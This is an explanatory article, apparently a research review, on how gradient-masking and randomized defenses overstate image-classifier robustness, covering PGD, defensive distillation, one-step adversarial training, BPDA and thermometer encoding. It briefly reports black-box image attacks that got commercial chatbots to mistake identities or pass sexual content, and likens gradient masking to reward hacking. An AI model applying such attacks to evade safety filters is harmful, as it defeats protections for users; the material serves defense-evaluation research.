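# Why randomized and gradient-hiding defenses mislead tests of AI robustness

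## What a robustness test measures and how it can overstate safety

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard illustration, adding a faint pattern computed from the model to a photograph of a panda makes an image classifier label it a gibbon with high confidence, though a person still sees a panda. Researchers described this effect in neural networks in 2013. Adversarial examples matter wherever someone gains from a model's mistake, for instance by getting a malicious file past a malware detector.

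A defense is any change to a model, its training or the handling of its inputs that is meant to stop such attacks. Researchers have proposed many defenses, and most looked strong when their creators tested them. But in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed that later work soon showed most of these evaluations to be wrong or incomplete. To understand how this can happen repeatedly, usually in good faith, we need to know what such a test can measure.

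### What the attacker may know and change

A threat model specifies what attackers want and know, what they may change, and what resources they may use. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim that a defense works is either impossible or trivial to refute.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to the input, under a stated measure of size. For images, the usual measure is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and the usual budget is 8/255, so the attacker may move each value up or down by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 such values, and the attacker may change each one independently. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026), a paper on fast training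 methods, still uses 8/255.

The number depends on the assumption that changes this small never alter what a picture shows, so a changed answer must be an error. Real attackers have no reason to stay within this budget and can rotate an image or put a sticker on the object. Carlini and colleagues therefore call the budget "highly limited", but defend it because a model that fails against such a restricted attacker will almost certainly fail against a freer one.

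White-box access means the attacker has the model's weights and the defense's full design. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. This makes attacks harder, but the model is still far from safe. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, altered images using public image encoders as stand-ins, then showed them to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2, whose weights they did not have. In attacks meant to make a model mistake one person for another or let sexual content through, the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the forbidden result) ranged from 22% to 100% across six models.

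Some defenses, called stochastic defenses, make random choices each time the model runs. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) follows the usual rule for testing them, which is that the attacker knows the distribution of the randomness but not the draw. For example, the attacker may know that the defense rotates each image by up to ten degrees, but cannot know the next angle. A fresh draw resembles an encryption key in that the defender can replace it at once and outsiders cannot extract it. A single random vector added to every output would not qualify as this kind of secret, because an attacker could recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

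### A worst case, measured from above

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Its true value is a worst case. Let *B*(*x*) be the set of all inputs within the budget of *x*, and let *f* be the model. For test inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ with correct labels *y*₁ to *y*ₙ,

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{x' \in B(x_i)} \mathbf{1}[f(x') = y_i]$$

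The bracket equals 1 when the model's label is right and 0 when it is wrong. Because of the minimum, an input counts toward the score only if the model correctly labels every allowed version of it in *B*(*x*).

Nobody can check every allowed version of an image. Even if its 3,072 values change only in whole steps, a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each, so the number of combinations can have about 3,780 digits. Random sampling helps little. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, but an attacker searches for one deliberately.

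A test runs an attack that tries some subset of *B*(*x*). The minimum over a subset can't be lower than the minimum over the whole set, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy for the same inputs. It is too high whenever the attack finds no adversarial example for an input that has one.

In *RobustBench*, a public benchmark of defended models, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues show how stronger attacks lower the upper bound on the same model's robust accuracy. Their example model correctly labels 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 images without an attack. Its robust accuracy is 58% under a simple attack and 54% under a better-tuned one. A variant with a different objective makes the model mislabel one more image, which lowers the figure to 52%.

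A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof, which is difficult to produce, and almost every entry on the RobustBench leaderboard has only an upper bound. One small network has both. Its designers proved a robust accuracy of at least 32.24%, and the strongest attack on record leaves 32.64%, so the true value is known to within half a point. But the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

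The error also affects how researchers develop defenses. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, describe the measured score as a surrogate for the real risk. Researchers who tune a defense to raise the score may improve only the surrogate, producing a model whose weaknesses are merely hidden from one kind of attack. Using search methods that need no gradients, Uesato and colleagues cut the accuracy of several published defenses to near zero.

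### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks on image classifiers use gradients. The loss *L* is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. Its gradient with respect to the input has one entry per pixel value, and each entry shows how fast the loss rises or falls as that value increases slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the model's weights, but an attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient to adjust the image.

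The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference method. It repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B(x)}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here *xᵗ* is the image after *t* steps, starting from the original or from a random point within the budget, θ is the model's weights, and *y* is the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓ*L* shows which way to move each pixel value to raise the loss. The sign function sgn keeps only that direction, as +1 or −1, and gives 0 where the gradient is zero. The step size α sets how far each value moves. The projection Π then moves any value outside the budget back to the budget's edge. The attack succeeds if the model mislabels the resulting image.

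*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses typical settings, with a budget ε of 8/255, a step size of ε/10, and 20 or 100 steps. Ten steps in one direction are enough to move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the budget, and the remaining steps let the attack change direction.

Researchers had a good reason to trust PGD. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but conceded that isolated points of much higher loss might exist. Their evidence came from ordinary networks and networks trained against PGD, so it could not cover later defenses with a different kind of loss surface.

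### When the gradient is no use

Gradient masking is any effect that makes a model's gradients useless for finding adversarial examples without removing those examples. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) explain it with a thought experiment in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* Suppose a classifier outputs "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". A tiny change to the image shifts those percentages, which shows an attacker which changes make "cat" more likely. If the classifier outputs only "airplane", most tiny changes have no effect on the output, and the gradient vanishes. But the model still classifies every image as it did before, so the same adversarial examples still fool it. The attacker can also train a similar model that does have gradients and build adversarial examples on it, which very often fool the original model too.

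Athalye and colleagues use a narrower term, obfuscated gradients, for gradient masking that follows from how the defense was built. They distinguish three types:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defense contains a step that has no useful derivative, such as rounding, or that is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defense draws random numbers, so a gradient from a single draw can point the wrong way.
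- Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink towards zero or grow without limit because the defense passes the input through a very long chain of computation.

The remedy in each case is an adaptive attack, which someone designs after the defense is fixed and with full knowledge of it. A well-known attack run at its default settings does not qualify, however strong its record, because it was tuned against earlier defenses and a new one may cause it to fail by accident.

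### A rounded classifier

A model with a single input can illustrate the whole problem. The input *x* is a number between 0 and 1, and the model's score *s* for the label "high" equals *x*. The model answers "high" when *s* exceeds 0.5 and "low" otherwise. The test set has ten inputs, 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The correct label is "low" for the first five and "high" for the last five, so the model gets all ten right. The budget is 0.08, and we assume, as with images, that a shift within the budget doesn't change the correct label.

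Only the inputs 0.45 and 0.55 are close enough to the threshold for an allowed shift to move them across it, so the true robust accuracy is 80%. PGD easily finds both shifts. For the input 0.45, the loss is −log(1 − *s*), which rises with *x*, so each step of ε/10 adds 0.008 to *x*. After six steps *x* is 0.498, and the seventh takes it to 0.506, which the model classifies as "high". PGD likewise moves 0.55 down across the threshold, so the test correctly returns 80%.

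Now add a "defense" that rounds the score up to the next tenth, *s* = ⌈10*x*⌉/10. The rounded score exceeds 0.5 exactly when *x* does, so the model gives the same label as before to every possible input. Its true robust accuracy is still 80%. But the score has become a staircase. At *x* = 0.45 it equals 0.5, and it stays there when *x* moves a little. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{dL}{dx} = \frac{dL}{ds}\cdot\frac{ds}{dx} = 2 \cdot 0 = 0$$

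The sign of zero is zero, so a PGD run that starts at 0.45 or 0.55 never moves. The test returns 100%, and giving the same attack more compute would not change that.

Random starting points would solve the tester's problem here, since about one in five of the allowed starting points around 0.45 already lies past the threshold. In an image with 3,072 values, a random start rarely works this way. A tester who knows about the rounding can attack more reliably by computing the gradient as though *s* were still *x*, while keeping the rounding when reading off the label. The seventh step then flips the label again. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), an attack technique from 2018, applies the same idea to real defenses.

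Goodfellow (2018) introduced the staircase in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, placing one with 255 steps in front of an ordinary, undefended network. With that many steps, the function looks like a straight line, and its only effect on the model is to reduce precision to 8 bits. But the staircase's derivative is zero almost everywhere. Goodfellow's target was CLEVER, a score that uses sampled gradients to estimate how large a change a model can withstand. Every sampled gradient would be zero, so CLEVER would rate a fragile network as highly robust.

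### Adversarial training and the current record

One defense from the same period has kept most of its measured robustness. Adversarial training, in the multi-step form of Mądry and colleagues, chooses the weights by solving

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in B(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right]$$

For each batch of training images, several steps of PGD against the current weights approximate the inner maximum, and an ordinary training step then lowers the loss on the altered images. The method adds no rounding, randomness or extra processing when the model runs, so an attacker can still follow the gradient but is less likely to find a change that fools the model.

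Mądry and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 46% for their model on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues, who tried to break defenses of this period, measured 47% and did not refute the original claims. RobustBench now lists the model at 44.04%, against 0.0% for a normally trained network that scores 94.78% on unaltered images. The model's true robust accuracy could be lower, because PGD only approximates the inner maximum and 44.04% is still an upper bound. But stronger attacks have lowered the measured figure by a few points, while reducing the robust accuracy of many other defenses to zero. Athalye and colleagues also note that training on ℓ∞ changes alone gives only limited robustness to changes measured in other ways.

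The highest robust accuracy on the leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 73.71%, achieved by a large adversarially trained network from 2024 whose training data included 300 million synthetic images. The highest on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, is 42.66%. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, surveyed the leaderboard in July and found 98 CIFAR-10 models for this budget, none newer than 2024. Bunzel also found that defended models were, on average, 7.59 points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images than undefended models of the same or similar architecture.

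RobustBench scores each model with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks: two self-tuning versions of PGD, one that looks for the smallest change that works, and one that uses no gradients. To keep the scores meaningful, RobustBench admits only models that have non-zero gradients in general, use no randomness and contain no optimization loop. Those conditions exclude the most obvious sources of obfuscated gradients. They do not exclude all of them, and the leaderboard therefore has a second column for the best attack anyone has found. In four cases somebody took an adversarially trained model, added a component, and reported a gain:

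| Dataset | Added component | Original model | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MeanSparse | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | MeanSparse | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | MeanSparse | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

MeanSparse suppresses small deviations of a network's internal values from their average, which flattens the function much as rounding does. The attackers bypassed it with BPDA. They attacked the neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation, by building adversarial examples on the original model and applying them to the modified one. In all four rows, the gain disappears and the modified model scores slightly below the original.

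## Defensive distillation and single-step adversarial training

The rounded classifier stops PGD because its gradient is exactly zero. Defensive distillation, introduced in 2015, had the same effect on real networks, though it was designed for a different purpose.

### How defensive distillation works

The last layer of a classifier produces one score *z* per class, also called a logit. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

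$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature *T* is normally 1. Raising it makes the probabilities more even. With two classes whose scores differ by 5, the higher-scoring class gets a probability of 99.3% at temperature 1 but only 51.2% at temperature 100. The ranking of the classes is the same at any temperature, so the label doesn't change.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed four steps:

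1. Train a network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on every training image at the same temperature and record the probabilities. A badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design on these "soft labels", still at temperature 100.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

Engineers already used distillation to compress a large network into a small one. Papernot and colleagues kept the size the same, because they wanted a smoother model. They expected soft labels to keep the network from fitting its training images too tightly. They also derived how much each probability changes with an input value *x*:

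$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x} = \frac{p_i}{T}\sum_l p_l\left(\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x}-\frac{\partial z_l}{\partial x}\right)$$

For fixed scores, a higher *T* reduces this sensitivity. They expected it to stay low when the temperature returned to 1, since the weights do not change, but added that this needed more formal analysis.

To test the defense, they used an attack some of them had published earlier. It changes a few pixels drastically to reach a chosen wrong class, and stops if it has not succeeded after altering 112 input values (an image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 784). They attacked each model 900 times, targeting all nine wrong classes for each of 100 images. At temperature 100, the attack success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, and accuracy on unaltered images dropped by less than 1.4 points. The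 following July, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defense also stopped the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient.

### Why the gradient disappeared

During training the softmax divides every score by 100, so the network learns to produce scores about 100 times larger. When the temperature is set back to 1, the scores are no longer scaled down. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, added up the absolute values of the ten scores for each digit and found that the total averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. The derivation above held the scores fixed, but in practice they grow with *T* and cancel the benefit.

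Suppose the correct class leads its only rival by 500 points. At temperature 1 the rival's probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{500}} \approx 10^{-217}$$

and the gradient of the loss is

$$\frac{dL}{dx} = \frac{p}{T}\left(\frac{dz_{\text{rival}}}{dx}-\frac{dz_{\text{correct}}}{dx}\right)$$

The smallest positive number that the usual 32-bit format can hold is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores *p* as zero and the whole gradient becomes zero. A lead of 500 is fairly high for this network, but any lead above about 104 has the same result. If the attacker first divides the scores by 100, which doesn't change the label, the lead shrinks to 5, *p* is 0.0067, and the gradient is usable again.

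The original paper already contained a clue that distillation was hiding gradients. Papernot and colleagues computed in 32-bit precision, and the distilled network's average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network. They took the smaller gradients as evidence of a smoother model. They also argued that existing attacks were close to optimal against any model, and that it was "not clear" how an attacker who knew about the distillation could adapt.

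### Attacking the scores

For their first attack, Carlini and Wagner adapted the one from the original test, dividing the scores by *T* before the softmax and making two smaller changes to how the attack picks pixels. Against an MNIST network distilled at temperature 100, it produced the chosen wrong class for 96.4% of images, changing 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and needed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that they had tuned the attack to distilled networks, so the difference doesn't show that distillation makes a network weaker.

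The older attack used the scores instead of the probabilities in its first published form, and that version also fails on distilled networks. Using the scores is therefore not enough by itself. The attack gives every score equal importance, so it may reject a useful pixel because changing that pixel also raises the score of a very unlikely class from −100 to −90. Distillation makes these irrelevant changes a hundred times larger.

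A month later Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, published a stronger attack that searches for the smallest change δ that works. It minimizes

$$\|\delta\| + c\cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\right)$$

Here *t* is the class the attacker wants, *c* balances the two terms, and κ sets how far *t* must lead. The formula contains no softmax, so the rounding problem never arises. The attack succeeded on 100% of images, on both datasets and under three measures of size. Because it has no fixed budget, that figure means little without the size of the changes. These are the averages for randomly chosen target classes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1:

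| Measure of the change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| Euclidean distance | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Largest single change (ℓ∞) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds "almost no value". That is slightly harsh for CIFAR-10, where two of the distances nearly doubled, but a distance of 0.023 is about 6/255, within the usual budget of 8/255.

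In the original temperature experiment, the attack's success rate on MNIST fell from 91% at temperature 1 to 24.67% at 5 and 0.45% at 100, so the defense seemed to strengthen as the temperature rose. Carlini and Wagner saw the same trend when they reran the old attack. With their own attack, the correlation between temperature and the average size of the change needed to fool the network was −0.05. Raising the temperature had therefore disabled the old attack but made the network hardly any more robust. Dividing the scores by the temperature *T* did not make FGSM effective, however, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

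### Transfer attacks and the name "gradient masking"

An attacker can also get past distillation without using the defended model's gradient. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained a substitute, a separate network that imitates the target. The attacker has the target label a small set of images and trains the substitute on those labels. The attacker then shifts the images in directions that strongly affect the substitute's output, has the target label the new images, and repeats the process. Adversarial examples built on the substitute are then sent to the target. Many of them transfer, meaning they fool the target too. A network hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples.

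The same researchers then distilled MNIST networks at temperatures 5, 10 and 100. FGSM failed when they ran it directly on these networks, but examples made on an undistilled substitute fooled the networks at every temperature. They named gradient masking in this paper and counted distillation as a case of it. Four of them had helped invent defensive distillation. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, a November 2016 survey by Papernot, McDaniel and two other researchers, concluded that transfer can defeat any defense that disrupts the search for adversarial examples but leaves the wrong predictions in place.

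This gives testers a simple check. Someone with white-box access can train a substitute too, so the best white-box attack is at least as strong as any transferred one. If transferred examples succeed more often than the direct attack, the direct attack is missing examples that exist. A failed transfer proves little, because adversarial examples don't always transfer. Carlini and Wagner made the check more sensitive by raising κ, so that the ordinary model misclassifies the example by a wide margin. Nearly all examples transferred between two ordinary MNIST networks at κ = 20, but they needed κ = 40 to transfer from an ordinary network to a distilled one. A higher κ can require a larger change to the image.

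In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that both attacks had broken the original defense and proposed a new version that keeps the temperature at 1 throughout. It runs the first network 20 times on each training image, switching off random neurons each time, and measures how much the scores vary. The second network has an extra "outlier" class, and the more the scores varied for an image, the more probability its training label gives to that class. The second network can then flag a suspicious input instead of mislabeling it.

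They tested this only on MNIST and called the evaluation preliminary. Accuracy on unaltered digits was 97.28%, against 98.41% without the defense. Transferred and direct attacks did about equally well, which is some evidence against gradient masking. But an attack based on Carlini and Wagner's still succeeded when κ was between 2 and 2.5. The original defense is broken, and nobody seems to have independently tested the new version.

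### A network that learns to weaken the attack

Defensive distillation loses the gradient to limited numerical precision. Adversarial training can also mask gradients, even without this numerical problem, if the attack used in training is too simple.

Multi-step adversarial training required a great deal of computation on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, therefore trained with one-step attacks. When they used FGSM, the network classified 76.6% of unaltered images correctly and 86% to 89% of attacked ones. An effective attack would have lowered accuracy. They called the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change to the image, and the change is so predictable that the network can learn to infer the label from it. They recommended one-step attacks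 that do not use the label.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports that label leaking still occurred without true labels. After one-step adversarial training, moving a small distance in the attack's direction could lower the loss instead of raising it.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained what goes wrong. One-step training solves

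$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L\left(\theta,\ x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)),\ y\right)\right]$$

The weights θ appear twice in the formula because they determine both how the network classifies the attacked image and which image the attack produces. Training can therefore lower the loss equally well in two ways. It can make the network resist every change within the budget, or it can bend the loss surface close to each image so that the gradient there points toward a change that doesn't fool the network. Tramèr and colleagues compared the second outcome to reward hacking, where an AI agent scores well on its objective through behavior its designer did not intend.

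Kurakin and colleagues used single-step adversarial training on an ImageNet network, an Inception v3. A one-step attack on the trained network reached 7% of the loss that a multi-step attack reached, compared with 19% on an ordinary Inception v3. Yet the trained network's average gradient was larger, 0.17 against 0.10, so a tester who only checked for zero gradients would have found nothing wrong.

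The table gives accuracy calculated from their published error rates, for a budget of 16/256. The one-step attack moves the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. "Random, then one step" uses half the budget for a random move and half for a gradient step. The last column shows the worst result from 20 transferred attacks.

| Network | No attack | One step | Random, then one step | Two steps | Worst transferred |
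|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 78.0% | 30.4% | 20.0% | 13.7% | 48.8% |
| Inception v3, one-step training | 78.0% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 41.7% | 59.2% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 80.4% | 49.3% | 43.7% | 30.1% | 55.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step training | 80.2% | 78.6% | 62.5% | 58.4% | 65.5% |

The adversarially trained Inception v3 loses fewer than 5 points of accuracy under the one-step attack. Adding a random move before the gradient step, within the same total budget, lowers its accuracy to 35.2%. That is lower than two gradient steps achieve, so near the image this network's gradient was less useful to an attacker than a random direction. Transferred attacks do more damage than the direct one-step attack to both trained networks, although they do less to both ordinary networks, as one would expect. The training did help somewhat, since the trained networks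 were more accurate than the ordinary ones under every attack in the table. But two steps is a weak test, and Kurakin and colleagues had already found their network vulnerable to longer attacks.

Examples built on the trained network were also weaker against other models. An ordinary Inception v4 classified 68.9% of them correctly, compared with 60.8% of those built on an ordinary Inception v3. The training had therefore weakened the attack itself. If it had only made the network resistant, examples built on that network should have fooled an undefended one as often as before.

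Adding the random move to the attack used in training did not fix this. An MNIST network trained that way was over 90% accurate against the randomized one-step attack but 18.0% against 20 steps of PGD.

As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the attacked images from other networks that have finished training, so the network being trained can't weaken them. With three such networks, Inception v3's accuracy under the worst transferred attack rose from 59.2% to 66.6%, while its accuracy under the direct one-step attack fell from 73.4% to 56.7%. Anyone using only the one-step test would have chosen the network that is easier to fool by transfer. After ensemble training, two gradient steps did more damage than a random move and one step, so the gradients were informative again and the network was easier to test. But it was still easy to attack,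 with error rates about as high as before under both of these white-box attacks.

An ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 placed first among 70 entries in the first round of a 2017 competition in which attackers could not see the models' weights. The competition scored defenses by their average accuracy over all submitted attacks, a measure that is much easier to score well on than robust accuracy. The eventual winner, a different defense, had an average accuracy of 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% under some attacks.

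*Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) also reports severe label leaking and gradient masking when training on ImageNet with a single step of 16 out of 255, and similar problems on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers at budgets of 12 or 16. For the ImageNet model, the solution was to train with two steps of 8.

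## Thermometer encoding and other input transformations at ICLR 2018

Distillation and one-step adversarial training hid gradients by accident, but by late 2017 some researchers had begun to count a missing gradient as a strength. To find out how common this was, Athalye and colleagues took as their sample the defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference.

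"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine ICLR 2018 defense papers that claimed robustness against a white-box attacker without a mathematical proof. It excluded ensemble adversarial training, which claimed only black-box security, and two defenses that had proofs. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and the attacks could not reduce their accuracy below the reported figures.

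In the table, 0.031 is the usual budget of 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. Budgets marked "RMS" limit the root-mean-square change, which is roughly the typical change per pixel value.

| Defense | Dataset | Budget | Original accuracy under attack | Later accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
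| Strongest input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 RMS | over 60% | 0% |
| Intrinsic-dimensionality detector | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | none reported | 5% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| Random pruning of neurons | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | single-step test only | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 RMS | 92% to 99% | 55% |
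| Multi-step adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 16% | not lowered |

The two Defense-GAN figures are only roughly comparable, because the original test put no limit on the size of the change.

Only four of the defenses had complete public code when the study appeared, so a skeptic could suspect that the attackers had broken poor reimplementations. In slides for a talk on the study, Carlini (2018) answered that the team had first reproduced the original results with the original, weaker attacks and then shown the new results to the defenses' authors. Carlini conceded that the team could still be wrong and pointed to its public code.

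The slides also list the complaint that Athalye and colleagues broke the parts of a defense separately but never the whole defense. They did test thermometer encoding and PixelDefend, each combined with adversarial training. They attacked the input transformations only one at a time, relying on earlier evidence that a combination is usually not much stronger than its strongest part.

### Backward pass differentiable approximation

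Several of the seven defenses put a preprocessor *g* in front of an ordinary classifier. The preprocessor might compress the image or reduce the number of colors, in the hope of wiping out the attacker's change while leaving the picture nearly intact. Let *L*(*u*) be the classifier's loss when it receives the image *u*. By the chain rule, the gradient that an attacker needs is

$$\nabla_x L(g(x)) = J_g(x)^{\top}\ \nabla_u L(u)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

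The Jacobian *J_g* describes how each of the preprocessor's output values changes with each input value. If *g* rounds or compresses, the Jacobian is zero or undefined, and so is the whole product. The other factor is still usable because it is the gradient of an ordinary network.

BPDA exploits the fact that the preprocessor was built to satisfy *g*(*x*) ≈ *x*. A function that nearly returns its input should behave, on average, as if its Jacobian were the identity matrix. Substituting the identity gives

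$$\nabla_x L(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u L(u)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

The attacker runs the image through the real preprocessor, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, and applies that gradient to the unprocessed image. Each step is slightly wrong, but the average over many steps is accurate enough to find an adversarial example. Researchers already knew this shortcut as the straight-through estimator.

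Some defenses contain a step that looks nothing like the identity, for instance one that turns a number into a code. Let *s* be that step, *v* the value that enters it and *w* = *s*(*v*) the value that leaves it. The attacker picks any differentiable function *h* that stays close to *s* and uses

$$\nabla_v L \approx J_h(v)^{\top}\ \nabla_w L\Big|_{w=s(v)}$$

Ordinary backpropagation handles the layers before and after. The special case sets *h* to the identity. The technique also works on a step that has a derivative, if that derivative is unhelpful.

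The stand-in must replace the real step only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it on both passes, the attack became useless against PixelDefend and many times weaker against thermometer encoding, because the attacker was optimizing against a system that didn't contain the defense.

For example, suppose *g* rounds a single input to the nearest quarter, and the classifier answers "high" for anything above 0.6. An input of 0.55 is rounded to 0.5, so the answer is "low". An attacker who wants the smallest change that works, and who replaces *g* with the identity on both the forward and backward passes, stops at about 0.61. But the real system rounds 0.61 to 0.5 and still answers "low". An attacker who keeps the real rounding on the forward pass can see at 0.61 that the attack hasn't worked yet. A few more steps in the same direction take the input past 0.625, where *g* jumps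 to 0.75 and the answer becomes "high".

### Thermometer encoding

Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, replaced each color value with a row of zeros and ones. With *l* levels, the *k*-th digit for a value *x* is

$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x > k/l\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With ten levels, thermometer encoding turns 0.66 into 1111110000, because 0.66 exceeds 0.1 through 0.6 but not 0.7. The idea came from a theory that adversarial examples exist because networks respond almost linearly to their inputs, which lets thousands of tiny changes add up. The encoding breaks this linearity because it changes in steps as the input value rises.

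An attacker can still change the encoding of many color values. A perturbation of up to 0.031 can't change the code for 0.66, because the neighboring thresholds, 0.6 and 0.7, are too far away, but it can push 0.69 past 0.7 and flip a digit. If color values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a little over half of them would lie within 0.031 of one of the nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9.

PGD cannot run directly on these discrete codes, so Buckman and colleagues built an attack that searches over them, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA). They used it to test their networks and, with seven steps, to train them adversarially. On CIFAR-10, the encoding alone kept 50% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.031. With adversarial training it reached 79.16%, which they presented as a new record under the strongest known white-box attack, up from a previous record of 50.00%.

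In their own tests, adversarial examples made on a standard adversarially trained network, without the encoding, cut the thermometer network's accuracy to 67%. As with distillation, these transferred examples did more damage than the direct attack, LS-PGA. LS-PGA was therefore missing adversarial examples, and the network's robust accuracy could not have been near 80%.

To apply BPDA, Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in

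$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\ 0),\ 1)$$

For 0.66 this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding each entry up recovers the code 1111110000. (The paper prints the operation as rounding down, which would turn every entry into zero and is evidently a slip.) The stand-in has slope 1 at the six levels that 0.66 exceeds and slope 0 at the rest, so the approximate gradient is a plain sum:

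$$\frac{dL}{dx} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{6}\frac{\partial L}{\partial \tau_k}$$

With this gradient, accuracy fell to 1% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. The encoding alone gave no measurable improvement over an ordinary network. For the adversarially trained version, the team reproduced the 80% accuracy figure with LS-PGA, but BPDA reduced accuracy to 30%.

That 30% is below the 47% that the study measured for multi-step adversarial training without the encoding. Adding the encoding therefore lowered robust accuracy by about 17 points, whereas the original test showed a gain of 29. The likely cause is the training attack. A network trained only on examples that LS-PGA can find does not learn to resist the ones LS-PGA misses, much as one-step training failed to prepare networks for PGD. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) later attacked a thermometer-encoded CIFAR-10 network by building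 adversarial examples on up to four substitute models, so it never needed a gradient through the encoding.

### Compression, smoothing and quilting

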